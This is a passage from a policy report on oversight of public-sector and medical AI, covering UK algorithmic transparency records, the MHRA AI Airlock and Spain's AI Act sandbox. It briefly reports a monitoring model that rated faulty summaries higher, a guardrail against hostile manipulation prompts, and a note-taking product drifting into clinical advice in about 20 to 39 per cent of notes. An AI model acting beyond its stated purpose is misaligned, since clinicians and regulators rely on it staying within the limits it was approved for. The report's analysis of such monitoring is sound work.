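| Later in May 2025 | over 70 | UK government |
| Spring 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

The figures for May 2024 and early May 2025 come from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and the next count comes from the UK government's *Working in the open*. The total of six records in May 2024 was about the same as the pilot alone had produced by October 2022, according to Zilka and colleagues. So hardly any public body seems to have published a record voluntarily in between, even though the form was better, the guidance was ready and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had expected more teams to adopt the standard independently.

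Announcing the requirement did not produce quick results either, partly because departments waited most of 2024 for its final scope. When the scope was published, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, welcomed the new records but thought it too early to judge the mandate. She pointed out that only four in ten people trusted the government to be transparent about its use of data, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*.

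Publication then sped up. The government promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that they did so. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the services that people deal with directly.

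Even for the departments, the result is only as reliable as their search for tools. A department that overlooked half its algorithms in March 2025 could still have kept the promise in full. Overlooked tools are hard to count, like the harmful conversations a monitor misses. To count them, someone outside the department would have to go through its contracts and software, list the tools that seem to be in scope, and check how many have records.

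### What the pilot left untested

The pilot could have tried such a search in one or two departments, but each team started with a tool it had already chosen. No team had to find out what the rest of its organisation was using, which became the first task under the mandate. The participants were also a poor match for the bodies the requirement covers. Of the 17 organisations in the mandate's first phase, apparently only the health department and the Cabinet Office, which then housed the government website's data team, had taken part in the pilot. Four of the nine pilot teams came from a city council or the police, which the requirement doesn't cover.

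Volunteers also needed little incentive, because they had already agreed to publish. For other bodies, an obvious drawback is that a record may attract press attention, as the guidance warns. The guidance also suggests that records will save work by answering freedom of information requests in advance. One of the police interviewees feared instead that a record would tell people enough to worry them but too little to reassure them. Departments with the most contentious tools, which the public most needs to know about, have the strongest reasons to delay.

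The pilot mostly tested whether the form worked for the people filling it in, and did much less to test whether it worked for readers. Public Law Project doubted that either tier had enough detail for people to understand, and therefore challenge, decisions made about them. Zilka and colleagues called for research with people affected by police tools. In May 2025, more than a year after the records became compulsory, the Government Digital Service was still planning to assess, in the coming year, whether they achieve their purpose.

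Drawing on their interviews, Zilka and colleagues warned that people who see no value in a mandatory form may give the minimum acceptable answers. To find out whether this is happening, someone would have to read the records, not just count them, and check, for example, how many contain a measured error rate.

The police case shows that a pilot achieves little without follow-up. Three police organisations took part, and the interviews revealed no overriding reason why the standard should not apply to forces, given suitable exemptions. By September 2024 the government had received only two police records, both from the pilot, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request. Police Scotland, one of the three participants, had not submitted any. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the Crime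 and Policing Bill that would require forces by law to disclose any algorithmic tool that might affect a person's rights. Two official committees had already asked for the standard to cover the police, but the previous government had not extended it to them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

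## The UK's AI Airlock and a monitoring dashboard tried in two hospitals

A transparency record describes an algorithm when a department fills in the form, so it can't show whether the algorithm still works a year later. In medicine, a decline in performance can harm patients, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has looked for ways to detect it in the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. In one of the first projects, a company tested a dashboard at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow to monitor software that reads chest X-rays. The dashboard displayed its data promptly and showed a worrying trend at Glasgow, but the trial was too small to explain the trend, and nobody worked out how large a change should trigger an alert. The government has since accepted recommendations for closer monitoring, but the monitoring duty now in force comes from regulations it drafted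 before the dashboard had produced any results.

### Four stages and three settings

The MHRA announced the Airlock in May 2024, with the health department, the NHS AI Lab and a coalition of approved bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices before sale. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) divides each project into four stages: orientation, plan, test and review. Staff studied the product and the rules that applied to it, then wrote a test plan with the company. They looked for gaps in the rules while the tests ran, then turned the findings into recommendations.

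The tests took place in three settings. A simulation was a workshop where regulators, clinicians, engineers and lawyers discussed a problem, and it could be held before a working product existed. In a virtual test, the company ran its product on real or artificial data in its own computing environment. In a real-world test, the product ran in a hospital on anonymised patient data, following the usual clinical process, but nobody used its output to decide a patient's care. This resembles shadow mode, except that clinicians could see the output, so the testers could watch how they reacted.

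About 40 organisations applied to the pilot during two weeks in autumn 2024. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five. Four finished, and the fifth became insolvent. For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, the MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven. Micro and small firms sent about three quarters of the applications in both rounds. The MHRA suggested that large organisations might have needed more than two weeks to get internal approval.

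Applicants for virtual or real-world tests had to supply their own data and testing environment, which favoured well-prepared firms, as the FCA's criteria had. The MHRA commissioned University of Nottingham researchers to evaluate the pilot. They found that the chosen companies already had well-developed ideas and would have liked more ambitious tests. There was little time for such tests, since the MHRA selected the companies in November 2024 and testing closed in March 2025.

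MHRA staff did not review the companies' technical files or see the datasets they used. The agency considered this appropriate because it wanted to find problems in the rules, not to approve products. The results below are therefore the companies' own, based on data the regulator did not check.

### A dashboard for AI that reads X-rays

Three of the four pilot products used language models to help clinicians with reports, guidelines or cancer treatment. The fourth, the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), was an oversight tool. Its maker, Newton's Tree, designed it to monitor other companies' AI products while hospitals use them.

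Hospitals usually guard against AI errors by having a clinician check the output. FAMOS responds to two weaknesses in that arrangement. A clinician who sees one patient at a time may not notice that the software has slowly become less accurate, and may also fall into automation bias and stop checking properly. Periodic audits can miss changes that happen very slowly or very quickly, so FAMOS tracks three measures continuously:

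| Measure | What it tracks | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Unusual or poor data going into the AI | A new scanner, different patients or badly taken images |
| AI output values | The AI's results over time | Drift |
| Agreement between staff and AI | How often staff accept the AI's result | Automation bias, if agreement is very high |

None of these measures needs a confirmed diagnosis, which may take weeks to arrive or never arrive, so they are easy to collect. But they are only indirect signs of error. If a hospital starts treating more people with pneumonia, the AI will correctly report more pneumonia, and the second measure will change even though nothing is wrong with the software.

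On the dashboard, an AI manufacturer can see anonymised trends for its own products at every site that uses them. A hospital can see every AI product on its own site and look into individual data. Oversight bodies such as the MHRA can see combined trends across products and sites, but not individual data. This protects privacy, but it would also hide some problems from the regulator. If staff at one hospital become less careful while staff at ten others do not, the combined figure will hardly move, and only that hospital will be able to investigate the cause.

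### What happened at Leeds and Glasgow

Newton's Tree installed the FAMOS dashboard at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, where it monitored chest X-ray software from Qure.ai and Annalise. The testers planned to include close to 3,000 patients across both sites. They would measure the share of eligible X-rays that FAMOS captured, how long the X-rays took to appear and how well the dashboard matched the source data.

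The MHRA's report contains only an interim analysis. X-rays reached the dashboard with minimal delay. Patients at the two sites were similar in age and sex, but Glasgow's images had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery patients had left on. Other outliers came from the patient's position or the direction of the X-ray. Glasgow's data also fell into four clusters, probably because four hospitals send images there. A hospital could use these findings to retrain the staff who take the images or to check the AI's accuracy separately for each source.

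The human part of the study was much smaller. Eight people, four at each site, read X-rays with the AI's suggestions, and 180 reports were reviewed, according to the summary of the MHRA's report. The testers matched the cases, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal X-rays and a balance of sexes and ages. The readers' agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable at Leeds and rose over time at Glasgow.

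The MHRA's case study treats the Glasgow trend as possible automation bias, but its summary describes "a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital and names fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience as contributing factors. The interim data do not support the summary's confidence.

A reader's rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show whether the reader is learning or has stopped checking. Suppose the AI is right about 90 X-rays in every 100. A perfect reader would agree with it 90 times, and a reader who accepts everything would agree 100 times. A trainee whose agreement rises from 80 to 88 may be getting better at reading X-rays, perhaps with the AI's help, but would look the same on the dashboard as one who is starting to trust the AI too much. Looking only at the X-rays that the AI got wrong would help tell them apart, because a learner should reject more of these over time and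 an over-reliant reader should accept more. At 90% accuracy, 180 X-rays would include about 18 of them, spread over eight readers and two hospitals. The case study does not report this comparison. The testers could have made it possible by planting wrong AI outputs, much as a chatbot developer can plant harmful conversations to test a monitor.

The sites also differed in more than one way:

| | Leeds | Glasgow |
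|---|---|---|
| Readers | Three radiographers, each with over ten years' experience, and one trainee | Four trainees |
| Hours | 9am to 5pm | Irregular, including nights and early mornings |
| Agreement with the AI | Fairly stable | Rose over time |

Matching the patients left inexperience and awkward hours as the main differences between the sites, but didn't separate their effects. Having four trainees work by day at Leeds, or four experienced radiographers work by night at Glasgow, would have helped to do so. The case study acknowledges that any one reader could also have produced the whole trend. If the 180 reports were evenly divided, each person read about 22.

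The MHRA describes the difference between the sites as statistically significant, but it is referring to a rise in "positive findings", which may not be the same as a rise in agreement. It doesn't give the size of the rise or the exact p-value. The testers also looked at the data before the study was complete, and examined several trends at once. Both practices make it more likely that at least one result will pass the usual 5% test by chance, unless the analysis corrects for them.

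The label "real-time" is fair for the software, because FAMOS could display each X-ray quickly after processing it, but it doesn't describe the evidence about people well. The case study describes the design as a retrospective observational trial, which normally means that the X-rays already existed when the study began. Newton's Tree recruited the readers for the study, and half of their cases were abnormal, which made errors easier to study but differs from routine work. The readers may also have taken less care than usual because no patient depended on the answer, or more because they knew that someone was studying them.

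The final analysis could answer some of these points, particularly if it follows each reader separately. It was still under way when the MHRA published its report in October 2025, and the agency's June 2026 report on the second phase doesn't include it.

### Nobody knew where to set the alarm

Newton's Tree and the MHRA set out to test whether the dashboard could show trends reliably, whether some trends indicate risk, whether trends fit into a hospital's risk management, and whether anyone can act on them. The interim results support the claim that the dashboard shows trends reliably and weakly support the claim that some trends indicate risk. They do little to settle the other two questions, because there was no accepted method for deciding when a change in one of the three measures should lead to action.

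The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose hospital staff read 100 X-rays a week with an AI and agree with it 90% of the time when nothing is wrong. If an alarm goes off whenever weekly agreement reaches 95%, chance alone will trigger it about three times a year. That is tolerable for one product, but a hospital with 20 AI products and three equally sensitive alarms for each would get about 180 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but real problems would go unnoticed for longer.

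Judging whether a change matters clinically is harder. A real rise in agreement from 90% to 93% might be harmless for one product and dangerous for another, depending on what happens to a patient when the AI is wrong. The MHRA advises manufacturers to set thresholds with both clinical and technical experts, perhaps in tiers, so that a small breach leads to extra monitoring and a larger one to intervention. This advice is sensible but includes no numbers or procedure for finding them.

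People at the MHRA's workshop on monitoring were also unsure who should respond to a warning. Manufacturers complained that hospitals did not engage with them, and hospitals complained about manufacturers. A warning could therefore reach several organisations without any of them treating it as theirs to investigate. The trial could have tested this by sending both hospitals an invented warning and recording who acted on it and how soon. Some participants also worried that staff could bury serious cases by reporting every disagreement with an AI to the Yellow Card scheme, through which clinicians and patients report problems with medical products.

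### No false answers in 436 questions

Another pilot product, SmartGuideline, shows why monitoring after sale is still needed even when pre-sale tests go well. It is a language model that answers clinicians' questions about national treatment guidelines. It looks up the relevant passages before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which should make it less likely to invent facts.

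SmartGuideline's maker, AutoMedica, compared it with ChatGPT-4o. In the main test, doctors put 436 questions to each system without knowing which one they were using. Human evaluators found no hallucinations, meaning plausible but false or unsupported statements, in SmartGuideline's answers and 23 in ChatGPT's, a rate of 5.3%. SmartGuideline failed to answer five questions and ChatGPT three. An earlier version of SmartGuideline had also produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, but it had failed to respond to 35 questions because its strict safety rules made it handle small changes in wording poorly. The later version still had some of this problem. It could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs referral, but could not answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

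The test found no hallucinations in 436 answers, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or one answer in 145. At that rate, clinicians asking 10,000 questions a day would get nearly 70 hallucinations. AutoMedica chose the size of the test to show a difference from a baseline it expected to fail about 5% of the time. The 436 answers were ample for that, but too few to show that hallucinations are rare by hospital standards. The risk assessment nevertheless gave SmartGuideline the lowest possible score for the likelihood of a hallucination.

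The comparison also makes the product look slightly better than it is. AutoMedica sorted ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations by cause, and some had more than one. Twelve involved correct information that did not match the source material, eight cited the wrong guideline, and only seven were factual errors, a rate of 1.6%. Wrong sources matter to a doctor who wants to check an answer, but a system that looks up guidelines will naturally cite them better than one that doesn't.

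The MHRA concluded that its guidance should encourage retrieval and a full set of safety tests after any change, in case other errors, such as missing answers, increase. It also conceded that some hallucinations may be too rare to appear before sale and would have to be caught through user reports.

In the pilot, Philips used a language model to monitor AI-generated summaries of radiology reports by scoring them. Two radiologists assessed 560 scores and disagreed with about a quarter of them. The model also gave higher scores to summaries that contained recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. A monitor like this can therefore score a summary higher because of a fault, and the MHRA warned that one model may reinforce another's errors.

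### What the second phase found

The second phase moved from single products to three shared problems: keeping a product within its intended purpose, measuring the performance of AI diagnostic tests, and managing updates and monitoring after sale. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) defines real-world testing as the use of retrospective or synthetic data, which is weaker than the term's ordinary meaning. Four of the seven companies took part only in workshops.

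The most informative test in a working setting involved TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Its maker tried two safety mechanisms, one to remove hallucinated content and another to stop users from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. Both worked in the virtual environment. In a shadow run under real conditions, the hallucination filter still worked, but the protection against manipulation made no significant difference because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. The virtual test therefore gave little indication of that protection's value in ordinary use, though it may still be worth having, since one determined user could do harm.

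Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes in the same test showed possible signs that TORTUS had gone beyond its stated purpose, for example by moving from note-taking towards clinical advice. With guardrails, about 20% did. The MHRA doesn't separate the two mechanisms' effects on this rate. Even 20% is high for a product whose legal classification depends on staying within its purpose.

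TORTUS also scored 0.989 for precision, which here roughly means that 99% of what it wrote was right. Workshop participants worried that a doctor who finds one mistake in every 90 or so items will probably start to skim and become more likely to miss the next one. The MHRA concluded more generally that the effectiveness of human oversight can change, and that manufacturers who rely on it should check whether it still works as users grow familiar with a product. It suggested tracking how long people spend on a review and how much they edit.

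This matches the possible over-reliance at Glasgow, but the two findings do not independently confirm each other, because the workshop participants were predicting what users would do and the Glasgow testers did not measure whether anyone missed an error. The proposed signals have the same weakness as the agreement measure. Shorter reviews may mean that a doctor is careless, or that the notes have improved and the doctor has learned where the mistakes usually are. Only counting the errors that reviewers miss would show which is true.

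The phase clarified the problem of thresholds but did not solve it. The MHRA repeatedly found that a change can be statistically detectable but clinically unimportant. A clinically important change can also be too hard to detect. A service that reads 100,000 scans a year could detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, which may not matter. A clinic that sees 30 patients a year with a rare disease could not reliably detect a fall from 90% to 75%, which would matter a great deal. One participant, Eye2Gene, looks for rare inherited eye diseases. In many of its cases genetic tests don't settle the diagnosis, so a clinic may not know how many of the AI's answers were wrong. DeepX AI, which helps to triage skin cancer, raised the concern that a good overall figure can conceal poor results for people with darker skin.

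The most practical work concerned PCCPs, the pre-approved plans for updates that US law has allowed since 2022. NHS England wrote one for Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. The plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. It sets out what can trigger each change, what evidence the change requires and who has to sign it off. The tool's ordinary monitoring already measures hallucinations and missing information, and an update has to pass on the same measures before it goes ahead. Using the same measures saves effort and prevents staff from approving an update on a test that ignores the faults they see every day. However, a badly chosen threshold will both miss drift and let poor updates through.

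DeepX AI explored whether a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could let a hospital gradually reduce the number of AI results that a clinician confirms. This would change the risk to patients without changing the code, so the MHRA advises judging a change by its effect on how people use the device as well as by its technical size.

Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase independently. Participants liked the workshops and trusted the MHRA's staff, though some found the sessions too theoretical or felt that people with regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts thought that testing needed six to twelve months. The most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clear guidance. Woodnewton relied on interviews, surveys and observation, so its evaluation is good evidence that people valued the programme but can't show whether the programme's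 conclusions about AI are correct.

### From the Airlock to 44 recommendations

The MHRA could turn the findings into rules through the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group it launched in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. Professor Alastair Denniston chaired the group. Its report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on September 10, 2026, and made 44 recommendations. The government accepted all of them on October 6 in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

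The findings page of the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists insights from the Airlock among the Commission's evidence, alongside polling, surveys, public discussions and a call for evidence. The Airlock therefore fed into the recommendations, but its effect on them is much harder to judge because the Commission heard similar things from other people.

| Subject | What the Airlock recommended | What the Commission recommended | Where else the idea appeared |
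|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale | Guidance on continuous monitoring, thresholds and follow-up | Surveillance tailored to AI, with escalation when performance degrades | The call for evidence and the technology industry |
| Reporting problems | More use of the existing reporting schemes | Clear, sometimes standardised, ways to report and share information (Recommendation 18) | The call for evidence |
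| Planned updates | PCCPs in law, with links to monitoring | PCCPs for adaptive devices (Recommendation 6) | US law and a draft UK regulation |

In its statement *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, says the Commission's proposals answer its call for oversight designed around adaptive AI. Its earlier response to the call for evidence had asked for drift monitoring and triggers for escalation. The 761 responses showed broad agreement that AI systems would increasingly need continuous monitoring. The Commission would very probably have recommended continuous monitoring even if Newton's Tree had never taken FAMOS to Glasgow.

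The recommendation on reporting has a similar history. The pilot found that clinicians and manufacturers underused the MHRA's reporting schemes, and Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a summary of the call for evidence, notes that many clinicians did not know the Yellow Card scheme covers AI devices. The Airlock's account reaches the same conclusion in more detail because it came from people who had tried to work out who should report what.

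PCCPs are the closest match in wording. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes Recommendation 6 as an approach that the FDA has already implemented. The UK government also published a draft regulation with PCCP provisions while the MHRA was still writing up the second phase, before either the Airlock or the Commission had formally recommended them. The published recommendations therefore can't have prompted the draft, though MHRA staff may well have used what they were learning when they helped with it. The Airlock adds a worked example in Safe Summarisation's plan, which could save a good deal of time in writing the guidance.

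The Airlock's more distinctive contribution is a warning from its second phase that clinicians may formally keep control of decisions while checking less and less. People who answered the call for evidence wanted clinicians to keep control. A rule that requires only the presence of a human reviewer would satisfy those respondents but would not address the possible decline in checking.

### The duties in force at the end of 2026

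The government accepted the recommendations but made no immediate legal changes, according to a November note by the law firm Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The government's response sets ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks after sale.

The monitoring duties come from the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) regulations of 2024, which took effect after the pilot closed. They require manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor how their devices perform in use, with more emphasis than before on continuous monitoring and real-world evidence. The MHRA based its pilot workshop on the forthcoming text, so the Airlock tested how companies might meet a duty the government had already written, much as Spain's sandbox did for the AI Act.

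The regulations leave open most of what FAMOS was meant to explore. The MHRA says it is still unclear which aspects of an AI system manufacturers should monitor, how often, and which signals indicate a meaningful change. The rules are designed for problems that appear as separate, detectable events, such as a wrong diagnosis, which manufacturers must report. Slow drift can therefore go unreported, as it can under the FDA's rules, and so can a gradual loss of attention among staff.

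PCCPs had a weaker legal footing. When the MHRA updated its phase 2 report in July 2026, they existed only in the draft regulation. The draft covered devices that an approved body has to assess, which left out the lowest-risk class and general diagnostic tests. The excluded devices include PANProfiler, a cancer test whose maker used the second phase to ask whether a PCCP could cover its updates.

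A third phase of the Airlock is funded for three years from April 2026, which should ease the shortage of time that participants complained about. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), another law firm's commentary, reports that the MHRA opened applications as the government accepted the recommendations in the Commission's report, which directly informed the themes for testing. *Reino Unido monitora dispositivos médicos com inteligência artificial*, an article on the Brazilian news site Notícias Manhã, says that the phase will concentrate on monitoring after sale, and that a draft plan for carrying out the recommendations is due in 2026 and a full one in spring 2027. No stronger source here confirms those dates, so they are best treated as provisional.

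The proposed powers make it more urgent to set the missing thresholds. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that, under the recommendations, the regulator could withdraw approval from AI products that stop working effectively and penalise developers whose products fall short. A manufacturer that lost its approval would want to know how far performance had to fall, over what period, and who would measure it. To answer, the MHRA would need trials that record the AI's actual errors, and how many of them staff catch, in enough hospitals to tell whether a product is failing or has only had a bad month.

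## Spain's sandbox for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Companies in the AI Airlock's workshops prepared for a monitoring duty that the British government had already written. Spain ran a larger exercise of this kind, a sandbox in which companies tried to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems before they applied. Eleven of the twelve chosen systems finished, and the sandbox produced 16 guides that any company can use. However, the participants checked their systems in simulated assessments, apparently without trying them on real users. About six weeks after the sandbox closed, a new law postponed the requirements by a year or more.

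The EU had been considering sandboxes for AI since at least 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers, recommended them as a way to promote innovation "without creating unacceptable risks" (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). The group wanted companies to have expert facilities for testing new products, and thought sandboxes could also help people learn to assess how experimental AI affects fundamental rights. Ahern traces the Act's two aims for sandboxes, faster innovation and better compliance, to this advice, and criticises legislators for not separating them clearly.

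### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and places few or no requirements on low-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, biometric identification or deciding who gets public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as an insulin pump, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Spanish pilot did not cover the Act's separate rules on marking AI output and on general-purpose models.

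Most of the duties fall on developers, which the Act calls providers, but some fall on deployers. The main duties are listed below, and most of them appear in an introductory guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find, test for and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | |
| Logging | Keep the logs that the system generates | Keep the logs that the system generates |
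| Human oversight | Make sure that people can oversee the system | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Meet the requirements and document how | |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and review data from use, and correct problems | Warn the developer of risks, and stop using the system if necessary |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the national authority | Report them to the developer and the national authority |

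Participants in the AI Airlock feared that reviewers would become less careful over time. A hospital could have this problem and still meet the deployer's duty on human oversight, because that duty concerns who does the checking.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Genicot and Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, explain that most developers will do this themselves, without an outside body. The FCA's sandbox could let firms test a product without first getting a full licence. A sandbox under the Act therefore can't offer most AI developers the same benefit, because they don't need a licence.

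European standards bodies are writing technical standards that fill in the details of the Act's requirements. A system whose developer follows them will be legally presumed to comply. The standards are late, so companies preparing in 2025 knew the requirements but had no agreed way to show that they had met them.

The developer has to reconsider compliance after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to the system's purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the original assessment did not foresee. A developer can therefore plan some changes in advance, much as a medical device maker does with a PCCP. AESIA gives the example of a police program that estimates whether a complaint is false. Using it to judge the statements of people under investigation would be a new purpose, so it would count as a substantial modification.

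### Testing in a sandbox or on real users

Article 57 of the Act covers sandboxes, and Article 60 covers testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside them. Genicot and Moraes compare the two in detail:

| | Sandbox | Real-world testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The developer and the authority agree it | The authority approves it |
| Authority's role | Must give guidance | No duty to guide, but may inspect without warning |
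| Time limit | No fixed limit | Six months, renewable once |
| Consent | Required for high-risk tests on real users | Required |
| Reporting | Exit report, public only if both sides agree | Entry in an EU database, with exceptions, and no exit report |
| Fines | None if the developer follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No explicit exemption |
| Harm to other people | Developer remains liable | Developer remains liable |

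The Act doesn't treat a real-world test as putting a product on the market, so a developer can try a system on people before completing a conformity assessment. The Act's bans still apply. A developer running such a test inside a sandbox has to meet the conditions for both real-world tests and sandboxes, although the authority can relax the time limit and a safeguard for elderly and disabled people. Genicot and Moraes find the exception to the safeguard concerning because legislators gave no reason for it.

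Scholars disagree about how much of the Act applies inside a sandbox, and so about how much the protection from fines matters. Genicot and Moraes point out that most of the Act's duties start when a system goes on sale or into use, while a sandbox takes place earlier. A participant who tests only in a laboratory would then have little to be fined for. Ahern favors the view that the relevant duties already apply, and takes the exemption from fines as confirmation. But the exemption could have a purpose even if they don't, because a participant who tests on real users could breach the conditions for doing so.

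Data protection law is a more practical concern because it applies as soon as a developer uses personal data, even in a laboratory. Article 57 extends the exemption to fines under other laws if the regulators responsible for those laws helped supervise the test. Genicot and Moraes doubt that this exemption will always hold, because the Act also leaves the powers of data protection authorities intact. This uncertainty would probably matter to a start-up deciding whether to join a sandbox.

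At the end of the sandbox, a participant can get written proof of what it completed and a report on the results. Authorities must take these documents into account in the participant's favour, but the documents don't create a presumption that the system complies. Following a harmonised standard does create that presumption, so a company that waits for the standards could end up in a stronger legal position than one that spent a year in a sandbox.

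### Twelve systems and a simulated assessment

Spain launched its sandbox project with the European Commission in 2022 and adopted a royal decree for it in November 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. At that stage the government expected the first round to last six months. According to Sifted's *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox* (2023), 52 organisations had expressed interest. The call for applications did not open until December 2024, after the Act had become law.

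*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024) described a one-year programme in three phases. Companies would receive training and advice on the requirements, work out what to change in their systems, and then go through a compliance check. The government received 44 applications and selected 12 systems, and work began in April 2025. AESIA's guide instead gives 41 proposals and five phases.

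Ahern lists selected systems for credit scoring, transcribing emergency communications, age verification, facial recognition, checking job applications against the requirements of a post, and matching freelancers with projects. Two others concerned critical infrastructure, one giving early warning of incidents in crowds and the other protecting data flows in electricity distribution. The rest were in machinery and health products, including an automated telephone service for monitoring patients.

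The government wanted this variety so that it could learn about many sectors, but it had only about two systems in each. If both recruitment tools had struggled to document their training data, nobody could have told whether the problem was common in recruitment software or specific to those two companies.

AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) describes the sandbox as a place to test systems "under real conditions" before launch. It reports training, advice and simulated conformity assessments. In the simulations, companies tested their risk management, data traceability and human oversight. They also tested technical performance, including robustness, error rates and bias between demographic groups. Neither AESIA nor the ministry mentions a trial on real users, so the sandbox probably didn't include one.

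A simulated assessment can show that a company has the right documents and acceptable measured error rates, but not how a busy recruiter uses a candidate's score or whether the person overseeing a facial recognition system ever overrules it. The sandbox therefore provides little evidence about whether human oversight works in practice, even though oversight was one of the requirements it covered.

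Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced the sandbox's closure on June 12, 2026, about 14 months after it started, in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Eleven systems had completed the programme and received diplomas. The announcement doesn't explain what happened to the twelfth. AESIA had listed measuring the real impact of the Act's obligations among the sandbox's purposes, but the announcement omits the information that would show it: how many systems would have passed the assessment at the start, how many passed at the end, which requirements caused the most trouble, and how many hours the work took.

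### Sixteen guides

The main product of the sandbox is a set of guides published on December 16, 2025. Two are introductory, 13 cover technical requirements and one provides checklists. *Spanish AI regulatory sandbox pilot guidelines for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, lists the 13 subjects as conformity assessment, quality management, risk management, human oversight, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, records, monitoring after release, serious incidents and technical documentation.

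Officials had drafted the guides before the sandbox began. Participants used the drafts, and officials revised them with help from the participants, outside experts and the authorities likely to enforce the Act. Testing the guides was therefore one of the sandbox's main purposes, much as the British government tested its transparency form with nine public bodies. The guides aren't binding, and AESIA presents them as practical advice until European standards are ready.

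The guides explain the Act's requirements in more practical terms, including the requirement to monitor a product after release. The Act defines a monitoring system as everything a developer does to collect and review experience from the use of its product, so that it can quickly identify any need for corrective or preventive action. AESIA's introductory guide applies this to an insulin pump that uses AI to decide the dose. The maker needs a procedure for collecting data on the pump's behavior and opinions from the hospitals that supply it to patients. It should use these to find and correct errors, and it must notify the authority of incidents.

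This makes clear who has to do what, and a small company could start planning from it. But a developer still has to decide how big a change should prompt action. Suppose 2,000 patients use the pump and it normally causes 200 episodes of dangerously low blood sugar a year, or about 17 a month. If a software update raised the risk by 20%, the maker would see about 20 episodes the next month, which is well within normal variation. The maker would need about a year of data to be reasonably sure the risk had risen. The Airlock trial had the same problem, since nobody knew where to set the alarm. AESIA covers monitoring in a separate technical guide, and the introductory example doesn't set a threshold.

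The introductory guide's example of a serious incident is similarly limited because any company could classify it easily. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. AESIA describes a pump that kills or seriously harms a patient by delivering the wrong dose. It is harder to decide whether to report a wrong dose that a patient noticed and corrected by eating something sweet, or a promotion system that ranked women slightly lower for six months. Officials could have given all 12 companies the same list of borderline cases and compared their answers.

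The guides' recurring examples are hypothetical. They include an insulin pump, a false-complaint detector, and systems for recording working hours, promoting staff and awarding benefits. Invented examples protect the participants' secrets and are easy to follow, but they don't show what went wrong in the real systems.

AESIA decided to publish the guides because it had seen them help the participants. But the participants also had training, consultants and a group of 40 expert advisers, whereas most readers will have only the guides. To find out whether the guides work on their own, officials could have sent them to the 32 rejected applicants and compared the quality of the two groups' assessments.

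### The requirements move to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk requirements for Annex III uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the Spanish sandbox closed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the date is now August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators blamed late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They expected these delays to make compliance much more expensive.

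The delay reduced the value of taking part. In 2023 Carme Artigas, then Spain's AI minister, told Sifted that participants would gain a competitive advantage by preparing before the rules came into force. Their competitors now have 16 more months to prepare for Annex III uses and 12 more for AI in Annex I products, and will probably have standards that give them a presumption of compliance. Participants will also have to update their assessments if they significantly change their systems before the requirements start.

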